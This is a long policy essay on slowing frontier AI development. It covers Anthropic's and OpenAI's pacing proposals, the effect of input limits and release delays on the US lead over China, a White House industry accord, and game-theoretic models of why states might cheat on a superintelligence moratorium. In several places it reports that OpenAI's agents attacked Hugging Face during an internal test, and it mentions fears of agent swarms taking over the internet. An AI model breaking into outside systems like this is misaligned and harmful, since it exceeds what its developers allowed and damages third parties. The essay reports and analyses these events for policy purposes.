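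That lack of concern might not last, however. A crash program would be visible to satellites, and American leaders already say in public that the winner takes everything. If a dramatic demonstration changed Beijing's mind late in the race, Chinese leaders would have to decide quickly, with no agreed escalation ladder and no experience of managing such a crisis. If they never changed their minds, MAIM would not restrain the United States, and an American laboratory could race to build a system it was unable to control without any rival trying to stop it.

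## Slowing down without a treaty

If racing makes accidents and war more likely, the United States could slow its own laboratories down without waiting for China to agree. Regulators could limit the compute that companies use for training, or restrict the use of AI in AI research. They could require companies to wait longer before releasing finished models. They could also set capability thresholds that no company may cross until it proves its safeguards work. Companies could adopt any of these limits voluntarily, but a company that acts alone will lose ground to its American competitors well before it loses any to China.

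In July 2026, AI company employees published an open letter on the idea, titled "Pacing the Frontier". Anthropic and OpenAI have since made their own detailed proposals.

### Amodei's three steps and five principles

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. He thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense, because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers of stronger models from the weak ones of that time. He now favors slowing down because AI has begun to speed up AI research and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over the whole internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities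 could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used the time well.

His plan had three steps:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments and report incidents.
- **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
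- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step immediately. The second has a legal problem. American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce, and a joint promise to delay better models could look like such an agreement. Amodei concedes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support. A law setting the same limits for every company would largely avoid the problem, because the companies would not need a private agreement.

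On November 30, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined such a law. It rests on five principles, which Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets out in detail:

1. **Risk assessment.** Companies assess the risks when they start training a new frontier model and when they start using it internally, as well as when they release it. They also disclose serious incidents.
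2. **Testing and auditing.** A government agency, or third parties it approves, tests the models. The authorities can block the release, training or internal use of a model that poses an unacceptable risk.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** The law makes the September commitment compulsory.
4. **A speed limit on recursive self-improvement.** A company that has trained a much more capable model waits about 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next generation. The agency can extend the wait.
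5. **Pacing the frontier.** A model that reaches a given level of capability has to meet safety and security standards for that level. If it doesn't, the authorities can stop the company from training or deploying it.

Anthropic had already proposed mandatory testing in June, comparing AI models to aircraft that need an inspection before they ship. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the June rules would have covered only developers that train models with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. The November principles put more weight on what happens inside a company before release. That is an improvement, because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test.

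The fourth principle is the most novel. If every round of self-improvement has to use the newest model, a 90-day wait allows about four rounds a year and a 60-day wait about six. The limit would barely affect a company that needs a year to build each generation, but it would greatly slow one whose AI could build a generation in two weeks. It doesn't limit how much a model can improve in each round, and a company might avoid it by improving its models in steps too small to count. The law would need a good definition of "much more capable", and nobody has offered one yet.

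### What Anthropic has done so far

Anthropic is trying out a 14-day version of the wait, which would allow up to 26 rounds a year and exempts safety and security research. Mynavi News reports that Amodei regards this as a first step. The company has also postponed its next model's pretraining from November to January. In pretraining, a model learns to predict a huge body of text. Anthropic will wait longer if its security and alignment work is not good enough by January, but smaller experiments continue. It has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and is moving more than 100 others.

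According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile blog post, Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. That description is reasonable for one company in a close race, but the delay has done little to slow the industry. Google released four frontier models between mid-October and November 18, by Freedom Bunker's count, and Anthropic itself released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, according to the Bulgarian news site Actualno.

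Six researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, have had access similar to employees' at Anthropic since mid-October, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*. METR estimated that the pace of AI research progress at Anthropic had doubled by October, probably because of automation, and saw no reason why it would not increase further. The true figure could be anything from a 30 percent speedup to a tripling (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key*). Anthropic did not let METR compare the computing resources it devotes to capabilities with those it devotes to safety. It also stopped METR from publishing the company's own assessment of its progress on fundamental algorithms. A regulator limiting the pace of AI development would especially want both pieces of information.

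Such restrictions support a warning in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, September 2026). Bank supervisors can work inside banks because the government requires banks to admit them and can impose heavy fines. Evaluators have much less power when they depend on a company's goodwill, earn a fraction of what its staff earn and may hope to work there. Karpf compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to expose fraud at its client Enron. The METR report shows that even weak evaluators can publish inconvenient findings, but Anthropic decided what they could look at. Amodei's third principle would fix this only if the law also protected evaluators' access and independence.

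### OpenAI's thresholds

On the same day as Amodei's second essay, OpenAI published a statement, *People must remain in control of the future*. In it, OpenAI calls for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", arguing that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond their understanding. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. For the first threshold, OpenAI would concentrate on monitorability, or how well people can follow what a model is doing.

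Amodei's waiting period limits how fast AI can improve, whereas OpenAI's thresholds limit how capable it can become before safety catches up. A threshold is the stronger measure if a safety problem proves very hard, because a waiting period expires whether or not anyone has solved it. In its statement, OpenAI does not say where any threshold should be. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, described the proposal as "a high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*.

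OpenAI wants to base the thresholds mainly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, made the case a week earlier. A language model reads a text one token at a time and gives a probability to every possible next token. Its score depends on the probability it gave to the token that really came next:

log-perplexity = average of −ln(probability given to the actual next token)

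perplexity = e^(log-perplexity)

A model that always gives the right token a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely options. Lower perplexity is better. OpenAI's log-perplexity fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, to below 0.8 for recent models, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. If those figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell from 2.7 to about 2.2, and the typical probability for the right token rose only from 37 to 45 percent. Over the same period, models learned to do advanced mathematics and break into computer systems.

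Pachocki favors the measure because, he argues, surprising new abilities mostly emerge when models get better at prediction. The measure would also work regardless of how much of the research AI had done. A limit on compute alone would miss improvements in efficiency, as a METR staff member pointed out in a comment reproduced in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

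Mint's *Explained* lists four problems with perplexity as a measure that Pachocki himself acknowledges. Companies use different test texts and training data, so their scores are hard to compare. Perplexity doesn't correspond to any task people care about. It ignores improvements made after pretraining, including the step-by-step reasoning that has greatly increased what models can do. And nobody knows the lowest possible score, since some of any text is unpredictable.

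A threshold is hard to choose because the lowest possible log-perplexity is unknown. Suppose it were 0.7. A model that improved from 0.99 to 0.94 would have removed 17 percent of its avoidable error, while one that improved from 0.80 to 0.75 would have removed half. The same change could therefore be a modest advance at one time and a much larger one later.

The third problem, which is worse for safety, is that a company at its perplexity limit could build a far more dangerous model without breaking the rule. It could do this by putting more compute into reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining and already takes much of American companies' compute. It might also train on less text of the kind used in the test, so that its model seemed weaker than it was. Perplexity could be a useful early warning, but a limit would have to include tests of the finished model. OpenAI accepts that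 other evaluations are necessary. PYMNTS notes that Pachocki has proposed neither a first limit nor a date.

### What input limits would do to the lead

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, made the usual case against slowing down without a treaty when he said that the United States was only six to nine months ahead and "every month counts" (quoted by 80,000 Hours). If American laboratories stopped for six months and Chinese laboratories carried on at full speed, most of the lead would disappear. A December analysis in ChinaTalk questions whether Chinese laboratories would carry on at full speed. It concludes that a slowdown is more compatible with keeping the lead than many people think, because Chinese laboratories depend so much on American progress.

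Its first scenario limits what American companies put into AI development, such as compute or automated research. The formula that converts compute into months shows why a large cut might cost less than it seems. Capability rises with each multiplication of compute, so halving American compute takes away only one doubling:

months lost = 12 × ln(2) / ln(yearly growth in effective compute)

This gives about three months if effective compute grows 13-fold a year, and about five months if it grows fivefold. The remaining lead then depends on how much Chinese laboratories still gain from drafting. The table starts from a lead of 6.5 months and a compute ratio of 16 to 1.

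| Yearly growth in effective compute | Months lost by halving US compute | Lead left if drafting is worth as many months as before | Lead left if drafting closes the same share of the gap as before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13-fold | 3.2 | 3.3 months | 4.9 months |
| 5-fold | 5.2 | 1.3 months | 4.9 months |

The last column is probably the better guide after the first few months, because a follower gains less from copying as it gets closer to the leader, and nothing once it has caught up. Right after the cut, however, Chinese laboratories could still learn from American models already on the market, so the lead might at first shrink toward the lower figures. Some lead remains under either assumption, which agrees with ChinaTalk's conclusion that the United States would lose a chunk of its lead under input limits, but probably not all of it.

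This result depends on several assumptions, and changing them could reverse it. The loss happens only once if American compute grows as fast after the cut as before. A limit on growth would shrink the lead every year. If American effective compute grew fivefold a year instead of 13-fold, American laboratories would need a year to make the progress that used to take seven and a half months. If Chinese laboratories kept up the old pace, a 6.5-month lead would disappear in less than a year and a half.

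The calculation also assumes that China gets no extra chips. If American companies had to buy fewer, Nvidia would look for other customers, and Chinese companies would be eager to buy whatever export rules allowed. A limit on how companies use their chips would be safer in this respect than a limit on how many they own. The chips would stay in the United States, where companies could use them for safety research, and the government could lift the limit if Chinese models came too close.

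Automated AI research could change the result more than anything else. Suppose, with invented numbers, that automation doubles the pace of progress and only the United States bans it. Chinese laboratories, 6.5 months behind, reach the level of AI needed for automation 6.5 months later. They then gain a month on the Americans every month and draw level about 13 months after the ban began. A shortage of chips would probably make Chinese automation less effective. Restricting the use of AI in AI research is the measure most likely to prevent a loss of control, but it could also lose the United States the most ground if China doesn't follow.

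### What release delays would do

In ChinaTalk's second scenario, American companies keep building at full speed but test new models for longer before releasing them. If learning from released American models saves China about six months, and American companies hold their models back for an extra six, Chinese laboratories lose about six months' worth of new models to learn from. ChinaTalk expects the true gap between the two countries to stay about the same or even widen.

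Recent events give this some support. Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, planned to release its next flagship model in November but has fallen behind, partly because American companies have become better at preventing distillation, according to an anonymous source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Delaying American releases would have a similar effect, since it would also deprive Chinese developers of new models to copy. Z.AI's case is not a clean test, though, because new limits on renting American chips abroad may push the launch back further, and the company has meanwhile released a smaller model that it says performs like a much larger one.

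The argument fails if Chinese spies can steal models that American companies have not released. An extra six-month delay in releasing models would also be hard to sustain politically. For a while, the best American models on sale would be about as good as the best Chinese ones, and newspapers would report that China had caught up, even if American laboratories had far better models. ChinaTalk expects the delay to cost American companies money, though it doubts that all the lost revenue would go to their Chinese rivals.

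A release delay gives companies and governments time to repair software flaws that a new model could exploit. It does much less to prevent loss of control, because the model already exists and its makers can use it to build the next one, so ChinaTalk doesn't count release delays as pacing. Release delays protect the American lead well because they don't slow the growth of American capabilities.

### The White House accord

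On September 29, Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of oversight. Each company monitors its models during training and deployment for dangerous abilities in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and makes sure the models don't break into computer systems. An internal team checks that these controls work, and so does an independent auditor or evaluator. An independent committee of the board receives reports from both and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

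The accord is voluntary. It doesn't create a common auditor or specify how to test a model. None of its four layers limits the speed of development or requires a company to stop at any level of capability. It does say that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*.

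The companies were still setting dates two months later, when they met officials on December 3. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that by December 31 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for monitoring its models' alignment. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum standards for internal controls, and will aim to have its board committee meet to review compliance. These are useful precautions, and the promise to stop models from entering other systems responds directly to the July attack. But the measures would slow a company down only if an auditor found a serious problem and the board chose to act on it.

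### Opponents of pacing

Trump presents the accord as an alternative to regulation. "I think I'm seeing tremendous self-policing," he said after meeting the executives, according to ABP Live's *Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence’ AI Accord*. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called the accord a significant positive step that should give people more confidence in the technology. Companies know their own models better than any agency does, and they can change their precautions faster than Congress can change a law. But OpenAI was slow to discover that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face, which weakens the case for self-policing.

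Other opponents distrust the people proposing the limits. Karpf believes Amodei's concern is genuine but says all his proposals benefit Anthropic, which was preparing to go public when the first essay appeared and did so in November. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video startup, said Amodei had written pages about aligning AI but none about aligning the officials who would control it. According to Freedom Bunker, he also expects that rules made for companies that can afford many lawyers will let them shut out newcomers.

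The financial motive is real, but a mandatory wait would set back the leading company the most, and Anthropic led one widely used index in late September. The revenue and spending thresholds in Anthropic's June framework would also exempt most startups. Le Pogam's worry about officials is harder to answer, because an agency that can block training could favor some companies or punish others for political reasons. The clear procedures Amodei demands would only partly prevent this.

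Qian objects that a slowdown may never seem safe enough to start. Amodei says that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead, so he wants the lead to be as large as possible. When Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, nobody had a clear answer. Some ways of increasing the lead, including recursive self-improvement, are also things a slowdown is supposed to restrain. A government serious about pacing would have to say in advance how large a lead would be enough. Otherwise every Chinese success in robots or energy could become a reason to delay the slowdown.

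### Those who want more

Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei's measures are too weak. He expects that companies could write risk reports that satisfy the law without revealing much, and he sees little in the testing requirements that would force a company to act on a bad result. He also thinks Anthropic's decision to compete at the frontier encourages everyone to race toward superintelligence, however good an example the company sets on safety. Amodei calls a pause both infeasible and undesirable, partly because an authoritarian state might reach superintelligence first. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would support a pause that included every relevant country. The question is fair, because fear of China would not be a reason to reject a pause that included China.

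They agree on two points of law. Amodei wants federal rules to be a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and he doesn't want compliance with them to protect a company from lawsuits when its carelessness causes harm.

Senator Sanders and Representative Casar go much further by proposing to ban superintelligence. A ban would not rely on companies to judge their own safeguards, and it would still apply if alignment turned out to be far harder than Amodei expects. But it would need a workable legal definition of superintelligence, and the perplexity debate shows that capability is hard to measure even roughly. If other countries did not join, the United States would also have to stop for good while they continued. Drafting can keep followers behind a leader that is only moving slowly, but other countries could overtake the United States if it stopped.

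Democrats will take control of Congress in January, which may improve the chances of AI legislation, though Punto Informatico notes that Trump could veto it. Bills that the outgoing Congress has not passed will lapse, so supporters of a ban would have to introduce theirs in the new Congress. Overriding a veto would require two-thirds of both chambers, and therefore many Republican votes.

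## Why states might cheat on a moratorium

If China joined a moratorium, the United States would not have to stop while its main rival carried on, but each government would worry that the other was cheating. The temptation to cheat depends on what the agreement forbids, and even more on how dangerous each government believes superintelligence is.

### Two proposed agreements

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a full draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose leaders expect superintelligence built with anything like current methods to kill everyone. The treaty would create a coalition, led by the United States and China, to stop AI from becoming more capable, possibly for decades, while letting people keep using existing models. Its main limits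 apply to training and chips.

| Activity | Rule in the MIRI draft |
|---|---|
| Training a new model with more than 10^24 operations | Forbidden |
| Further training of an older model with more than 10^23 operations | Forbidden |
| Other training with more than 10^22 operations | Approved methods only, with permission from American and Chinese inspectors |
| Training with less than 10^22 operations | No oversight |
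| Keeping a cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips | Only in declared and monitored facilities |

These limits are strict. DeepSeek trained its V3 model of December 2024 with about 3 × 10^24 operations, so under the draft nobody could legally train it again. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need about a week for 10^22 operations and about two years for 10^24, so a small owner could make little progress in secret.

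The draft also bans research that would make general AI more capable or make inspections less reliable, with exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine. It treats any unauthorized training above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, so an accuser would not have to prove the violator's intent.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, written by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and five others, sets out a different agreement, called Plan A, as a year-by-year scenario. It recommends this plan but does not predict that it will happen. In the scenario, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, a year before superintelligence would otherwise have arrived, and delay superintelligence until 2040.

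Under Plan A, according to hardlyworking1 in *Executive summary*, countries declare their compute and pause all new training runs. After long negotiations, they resume training under "total research transparency", which requires frontier companies to publish their algorithms and give others access to their models. *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* adds that the deal bans rapid intelligence explosions driven by automated research. The plan has no global regulator. Rodriguez and Cox explain that each country would regulate its own companies and check on everyone else's.

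The plan's last safeguard is "mutually assured compute destruction", in which either superpower can destroy the other's compute if it accepts losing its own. This resembles MAIM, but it would be part of a treaty, which has the advantage that both sides would have agreed in advance what counts as a violation.

### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

Many opponents of a moratorium think the two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Aschenbrenner, for example, wrote in 2024 that "breakout" from an arms control agreement would be too easy, since a country a few months behind might stay behind forever.

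*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, replies that the game becomes a stag hunt if building superintelligence is dangerous enough for the builder. In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only if both stay at their posts, but either can catch a rabbit alone. Each prefers to wait for the stag if the other will wait, and to chase a rabbit if the other won't.

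The table applies the essay's model with invented numbers. A state gains 10 if it builds a superintelligence it can control, and loses 10 if its rival does. Both lose 90 if the builder loses control. If both build, they are equally likely to finish first.

| What happens | Average result for a state if the chance of disaster is 5% | If the chance of disaster is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0 | 0 |
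| It builds and its rival holds back | 5 | −10 |
| It holds back and its rival builds | −14 | −26 |
| Both build | −4.5 | −18 |

At 5 percent this is a prisoner's dilemma, because building is better in both cases (5 beats 0, and −4.5 beats −14). At 20 percent it is a stag hunt. A state that expects its rival to hold back should hold back too, because building would turn 0 into −10. If it expects its rival to build, it should still build. The game changes at a chance of disaster equal to

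gain from winning ÷ (gain from winning + loss from disaster)

which is 10 percent here. Hunter Ash, whom the essay quotes as an opponent of restraint, claims that deterrence would fail unless the chance of doom were "well north of 50%". By this formula he is right only if a disaster would be less bad than winning would be good. A reader of the essay raised a better objection, which is that leaders might hope superintelligence would save them from aging and death. If that tripled the gain from winning, the game would change at 25 percent instead of 10.

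A stag hunt still requires trust, which is why Katzke and Futerman call the race a trust dilemma. With a 20 percent chance of disaster, a state should hold back only if it thinks its rival is at least 44 percent likely to do the same. With a 12 percent chance, the figure is 81 percent. According to the essay, the chance of disaster at which the race becomes a stag hunt doesn't depend on how much a state fears losing, but a state that fears losing more needs more trust to hold back. If a rival's victory counted as a loss of 20 instead of 10, the 44 percent threshold would rise to 55 percent. A moratorium could therefore fail even if both governments wanted it, because neither was sure enough that the other would hold back.

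### What each government believes

A government acts on the danger it perceives, even if the true danger is different. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) calculate how much danger would be enough to make a state pause. In their model, each of two states either pauses or races, and a state that races and wins has a 15 percent chance of losing control of its AI. They express the harm from losing control as a multiple of the gain from winning safely.

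In the model, if two evenly matched enemies have little uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence, their choices depend on how the harm from losing control compares with the gain from winning. Both race if the harm is less than about 1.6 times the gain. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, the game is a stag hunt, in which each state does best to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races. Above 8.9 times, each state pauses even if the other races, because joining the race would add too much danger.

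The results are less encouraging when one side is ahead. Suppose the leader would finish first 90 percent of the time if both took full care. Whatever its rival does, the leader pauses once the harm from losing control is about equal to the gain from winning. The follower keeps racing until the harm is about 3.7 times the gain, because recklessness is its best chance of catching up. Between those values, the follower breaks a moratorium that the leader keeps.

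On this model, China would be the side more likely to cheat, and more so the further behind it was. This is a problem for Amodei's view that democracies should enlarge their lead to give themselves room to slow down, because a larger lead could make a Chinese promise to stop less credible.

Roussel and colleagues argue that perceptions of the danger are rising, which would make a moratorium more stable. They cite expert statements, opinion polls and the safety institutes that governments founded in 2023 and 2024. This evidence is thin and mostly Western. President Trump revoked one of their examples, President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, in January 2025. Xi Jinping has mentioned the risk of losing control in a speech, but that doesn't show how Beijing would weigh it against the risk of falling behind. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors have posts at the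 Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban. Its formulas are correct given its assumptions, but it assumes that the game is played only once and that both states agree on how bad a disaster would be.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk (2025)* reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In a nuclear standoff, a state that waits usually survives, so the more destructive a war would be, the stronger its reason to wait. In a race to AGI, the paper argues, a state can't reduce the chance of catastrophe by waiting, because its rival will build the system anyway. The expected harm from a catastrophe therefore doesn't affect its decision whether to race.

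This is correct when the rival is certain to build. In the table above, a state's average loss from disaster is 18 whether it joins a race already under way or stays out, so the risk of disaster doesn't affect its choice. But the risk does matter if the rival would hold back, which is what a treaty is meant to ensure. The two papers differ mainly over whether any agreement could assure a government that its rival will hold back.

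### RAND's models

RAND researchers have modeled the same problem twice. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) assumes that exactly one of two countries will develop AGI and that each can speed up by neglecting safety. When the advantage of being first exceeds the perceived risk, both countries are likely to speed up. When the risk is greater, cooperation becomes more stable, but the countries may still race because neither can gain by slowing down alone.

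Root's June 2026 paper models the rivalry in stages, starting with a single game of mutual sabotage. This game is a prisoner's dilemma in which both economies would grow fastest if the two countries cooperated.

The next model adds wonder weapons. These make misplaced trust more dangerous, because a country that cooperated with a cheat could lose its security as well as some growth. Root finds that wonder weapons intensify the competition.

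In the third model, countries play the game repeatedly. In many settings this makes cooperation easier, because a country that cheats today can expect punishment tomorrow. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each country gains 3 a year from cooperation and 1 from mutual sabotage. A country that cheats gains 5 for one year, after which the other retaliates forever. Cooperation can then last if each year has at least a 50 percent chance of being followed by another. But Root finds that repetition makes the rivalry worse in the race to AGI. This could be because a breakthrough would put the cheating country beyond punishment, so the gain from one successful violation would outweigh any later loss of trust.

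The possibility of pre-emptive strikes makes matters worse still, since each country has to fear an attack as well as a breakthrough. Only the final model includes dangers that accumulate for both countries, such as misuse, misalignment and the spread of the technology to others. These shared risks could create conditions for cooperation against proliferation. Root's models therefore support the essential point of the philosophy teacher's essay, that rivals might restrain themselves if they fear the technology as well as each other, but probably not otherwise.

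### When cheating pays

A state inside a moratorium compares what it would gain by cheating undetected with what it would lose if caught. It complies only if

chance of detection > gain if undetected ÷ (gain if undetected + cost if detected)

Suppose a state gains 10 if it cheats undetected and loses 5 if it is caught (again, invented numbers). It complies only if the chance of detection is above 10 ÷ 15, or two-thirds. At a 50 percent chance, it would gain 2.5 on average by cheating. Raising the penalty from 5 to 20 lowers the required chance to one-third, so severe penalties can partly make up for weak inspections.

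It is hard to impose a heavy penalty on a superpower. In the MIRI draft, the United States and China are the first members of an executive council that acts only by consensus. If one of them cheated, the other would probably have to punish it alone.

A lower chance of detection is enough to deter cheating if cheating also risks a disaster at home. In the next table, a disaster lowers the cheating state's payoff by 60, and it can happen only if the secret project goes undetected and reaches its goal.

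| Chance that an undetected project ends in disaster | Average gain from undetected cheating | Chance of detection needed for compliance |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 67% |
| 5% | 6.5 | 57% |
| 10% | 3 | 38% |
| 15% | −0.5 | None |

A government that puts the danger from superintelligence at 15 percent would comply with a moratorium even without inspections. But it would still want to inspect its rival, which might see no danger. The moratorium therefore has to be strict enough to deter the least worried member from cheating.

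The table also assumes that the rival is complying. A state that suspects its rival of cheating has more reason to cheat, so an agreement can collapse even if neither state had broken it. The suspicious state may expect a disaster whatever it does, in which case the fear of causing one no longer restrains it. It also gains more from cheating, because its own project might stop the rival from winning. If avoiding defeat is worth another 10 and the fear of disaster is gone, the chance of detection needed to deter cheating rises to 80 percent.

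### The Baruch Plan and the Soviet germ weapons

In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented the United Nations with a plan for international control of atomic energy. An international authority would own or control every dangerous nuclear activity, starting with uranium mining, and no country could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working.

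The Soviet Union wanted all bombs destroyed before controls began, and it insisted on keeping its veto. Under Baruch's plan, it would have had to open its territory and stop work on its own bomb while the United States still had a monopoly, and then trust the United States to disarm. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have disarmed before it could check what the Soviet Union was doing. Each government was asking the other to take the first risk, and the negotiations failed.

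The MIRI draft deals with part of this problem. China would have the same power as the United States on the executive council from the first day, and both countries would declare their chips within the same 120 days. In return, the draft drops Baruch's rule against vetoes, which would have made punishment more certain. Scher and colleagues also concede that the United States would lose its technological lead. Baruch's plan postponed such a sacrifice, and Washington may be no keener to make one now.

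The Biological Weapons Convention shows how a country could cheat after agreeing to a ban. The treaty opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It banned the development and production of germ weapons but had no inspections. A country that suspected a violation could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its germ weapons program, much of it inside an apparently civilian organization called Biopreparat. The program employed tens of thousands of people and worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. The United States voiced suspicions but could not prove them, and the program continued. A senior Biopreparat scientist defected to Britain in 1989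 and revealed much of it. President Boris Yeltsin of Russia acknowledged the program in 1992.

This case fits the compliance formula closely. Proof was unlikely and punishment was weak, so even a modest military gain could make cheating worthwhile. Some Soviet scientists also said they had believed the Americans were cheating. If Soviet leaders shared that belief, they could not use the agreement to check it, because it had no inspections.

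The Soviet case also suggests that fear of a technology may not be enough to keep states from cheating. Germ weapons endangered the people who made them, and the program continued even after an anthrax leak killed Soviet citizens. But a state can survive an anthrax leak, and a government that thought superintelligence might destroy it would have a much stronger reason to stop.

A moratorium on superintelligence would also have to work better than most treaties. Scher and colleagues point out that the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty generally gets credit for limiting the number of nuclear states, even though India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea acquired the bomb. If four states evaded a moratorium in the same way, it would fail if any one of them built a superintelligence that nobody could control.

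### Better algorithms during a halt

Even if every government stopped large training runs, researchers could keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less compute. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third each year. At that rate, in a little over four years, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take 10^24, the draft's legal limit.

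Such progress shortens the breakout time, the time a state would need to reach a forbidden capability once it began violating the agreement. Suppose a government that seized its monitored chips would need 12 months of training to build a dangerous model. If training became three times as efficient each year, it would need four months after one year of the halt, 40 days after two and about two weeks after three. By then, inspectors might notice the violation too late for anyone to act.

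Gains can also come suddenly. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute required about sevenfold, equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress.

The MIRI draft would ban the research and let its technical body lower the compute limits as methods improved. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such work, so governments could keep track of them. A ban would probably slow progress a lot, because the chip rules would already prevent large experiments. But people could still think about better methods, and a government could hide a few talented researchers much more easily than a data center.

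Plan A allows some progress and tries to limit what cheaters gain. One participant in the discussion *Additional research for Plan A* explains that the plan heavily limits algorithmic progress but lets compute grow, because algorithms spread to secret projects and chips do not. As legal data centers grow, a fixed number of hidden chips matters less. This is a clever answer to cheating, but the legal projects keep moving toward superintelligence. The approach also depends on those projects staying safe, since published algorithms would help a secret project too.

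A third option would be to dismantle the AI chips and the factories that make them. Scher and colleagues say that a country might need a decade or more to rebuild, which would give others ample time to intervene. They reject this option because people would also lose the use of safe AI. Dismantling would also make any chips a government had hidden far more valuable.

Automated research could defeat MIRI's draft treaty in its present form. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues wrote that the halt should begin before AI could do much of the work of AI research, because afterward governments would have to control how people use existing models as well as how they train new ones. METR's estimate of how much research at Anthropic has sped up since then suggests that a treaty signed now would already need some of those more intrusive controls.

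### How a halt would end

The longer a halt lasts, the more chances somebody has to cheat successfully, as hardlyworking1 notes. If the chance of a successful secret project were 3 percent a year (another invented figure), the chance of at least one would be 26 percent over 10 years and 60 percent over 30. Governments would also become less willing to accept the burdens of a halt if they saw no way for it to end.

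Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for lifting the restrictions. Alignment researchers would need a years-long record of solving the problems they set out to solve, and experts would have to agree that the researchers' methods would work on superintelligence. Governments would need strong controls on misuse and a single, globally monitored project to take development further. Leaders might add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power.

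These are sensible aims, but two rival governments could disagree for years about whether they had met them. A country that expected to do badly after the halt would have a reason to keep saying the evidence was insufficient. A fixed end date would avoid that dispute, but it would also encourage both countries to prepare to race when the halt ended, and to resume development shortly before then.

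Plan A's gradual route to 2040 partly avoids this choice, because development resumes under shared rules long before superintelligence arrives, but someone still has to decide when each step is safe. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical reply, objects that the plan explains in detail how governments would see each other's compute and threaten to destroy it, but contains no decision procedures. The objection is serious because, if Washington judged the next generation of models safe and Beijing did not, the threat to destroy compute could turn a technical disagreement into a military crisis.

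## Detecting and punishing violations

A government is unlikely to keep to a moratorium unless it has good reason to think its rival is keeping to it too. Most plans for checking this focus on AI chips. The main reason, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), is that frontier AI needs a lot of computing power. Chips are also physical objects that inspectors can count, whereas anyone can copy an algorithm.

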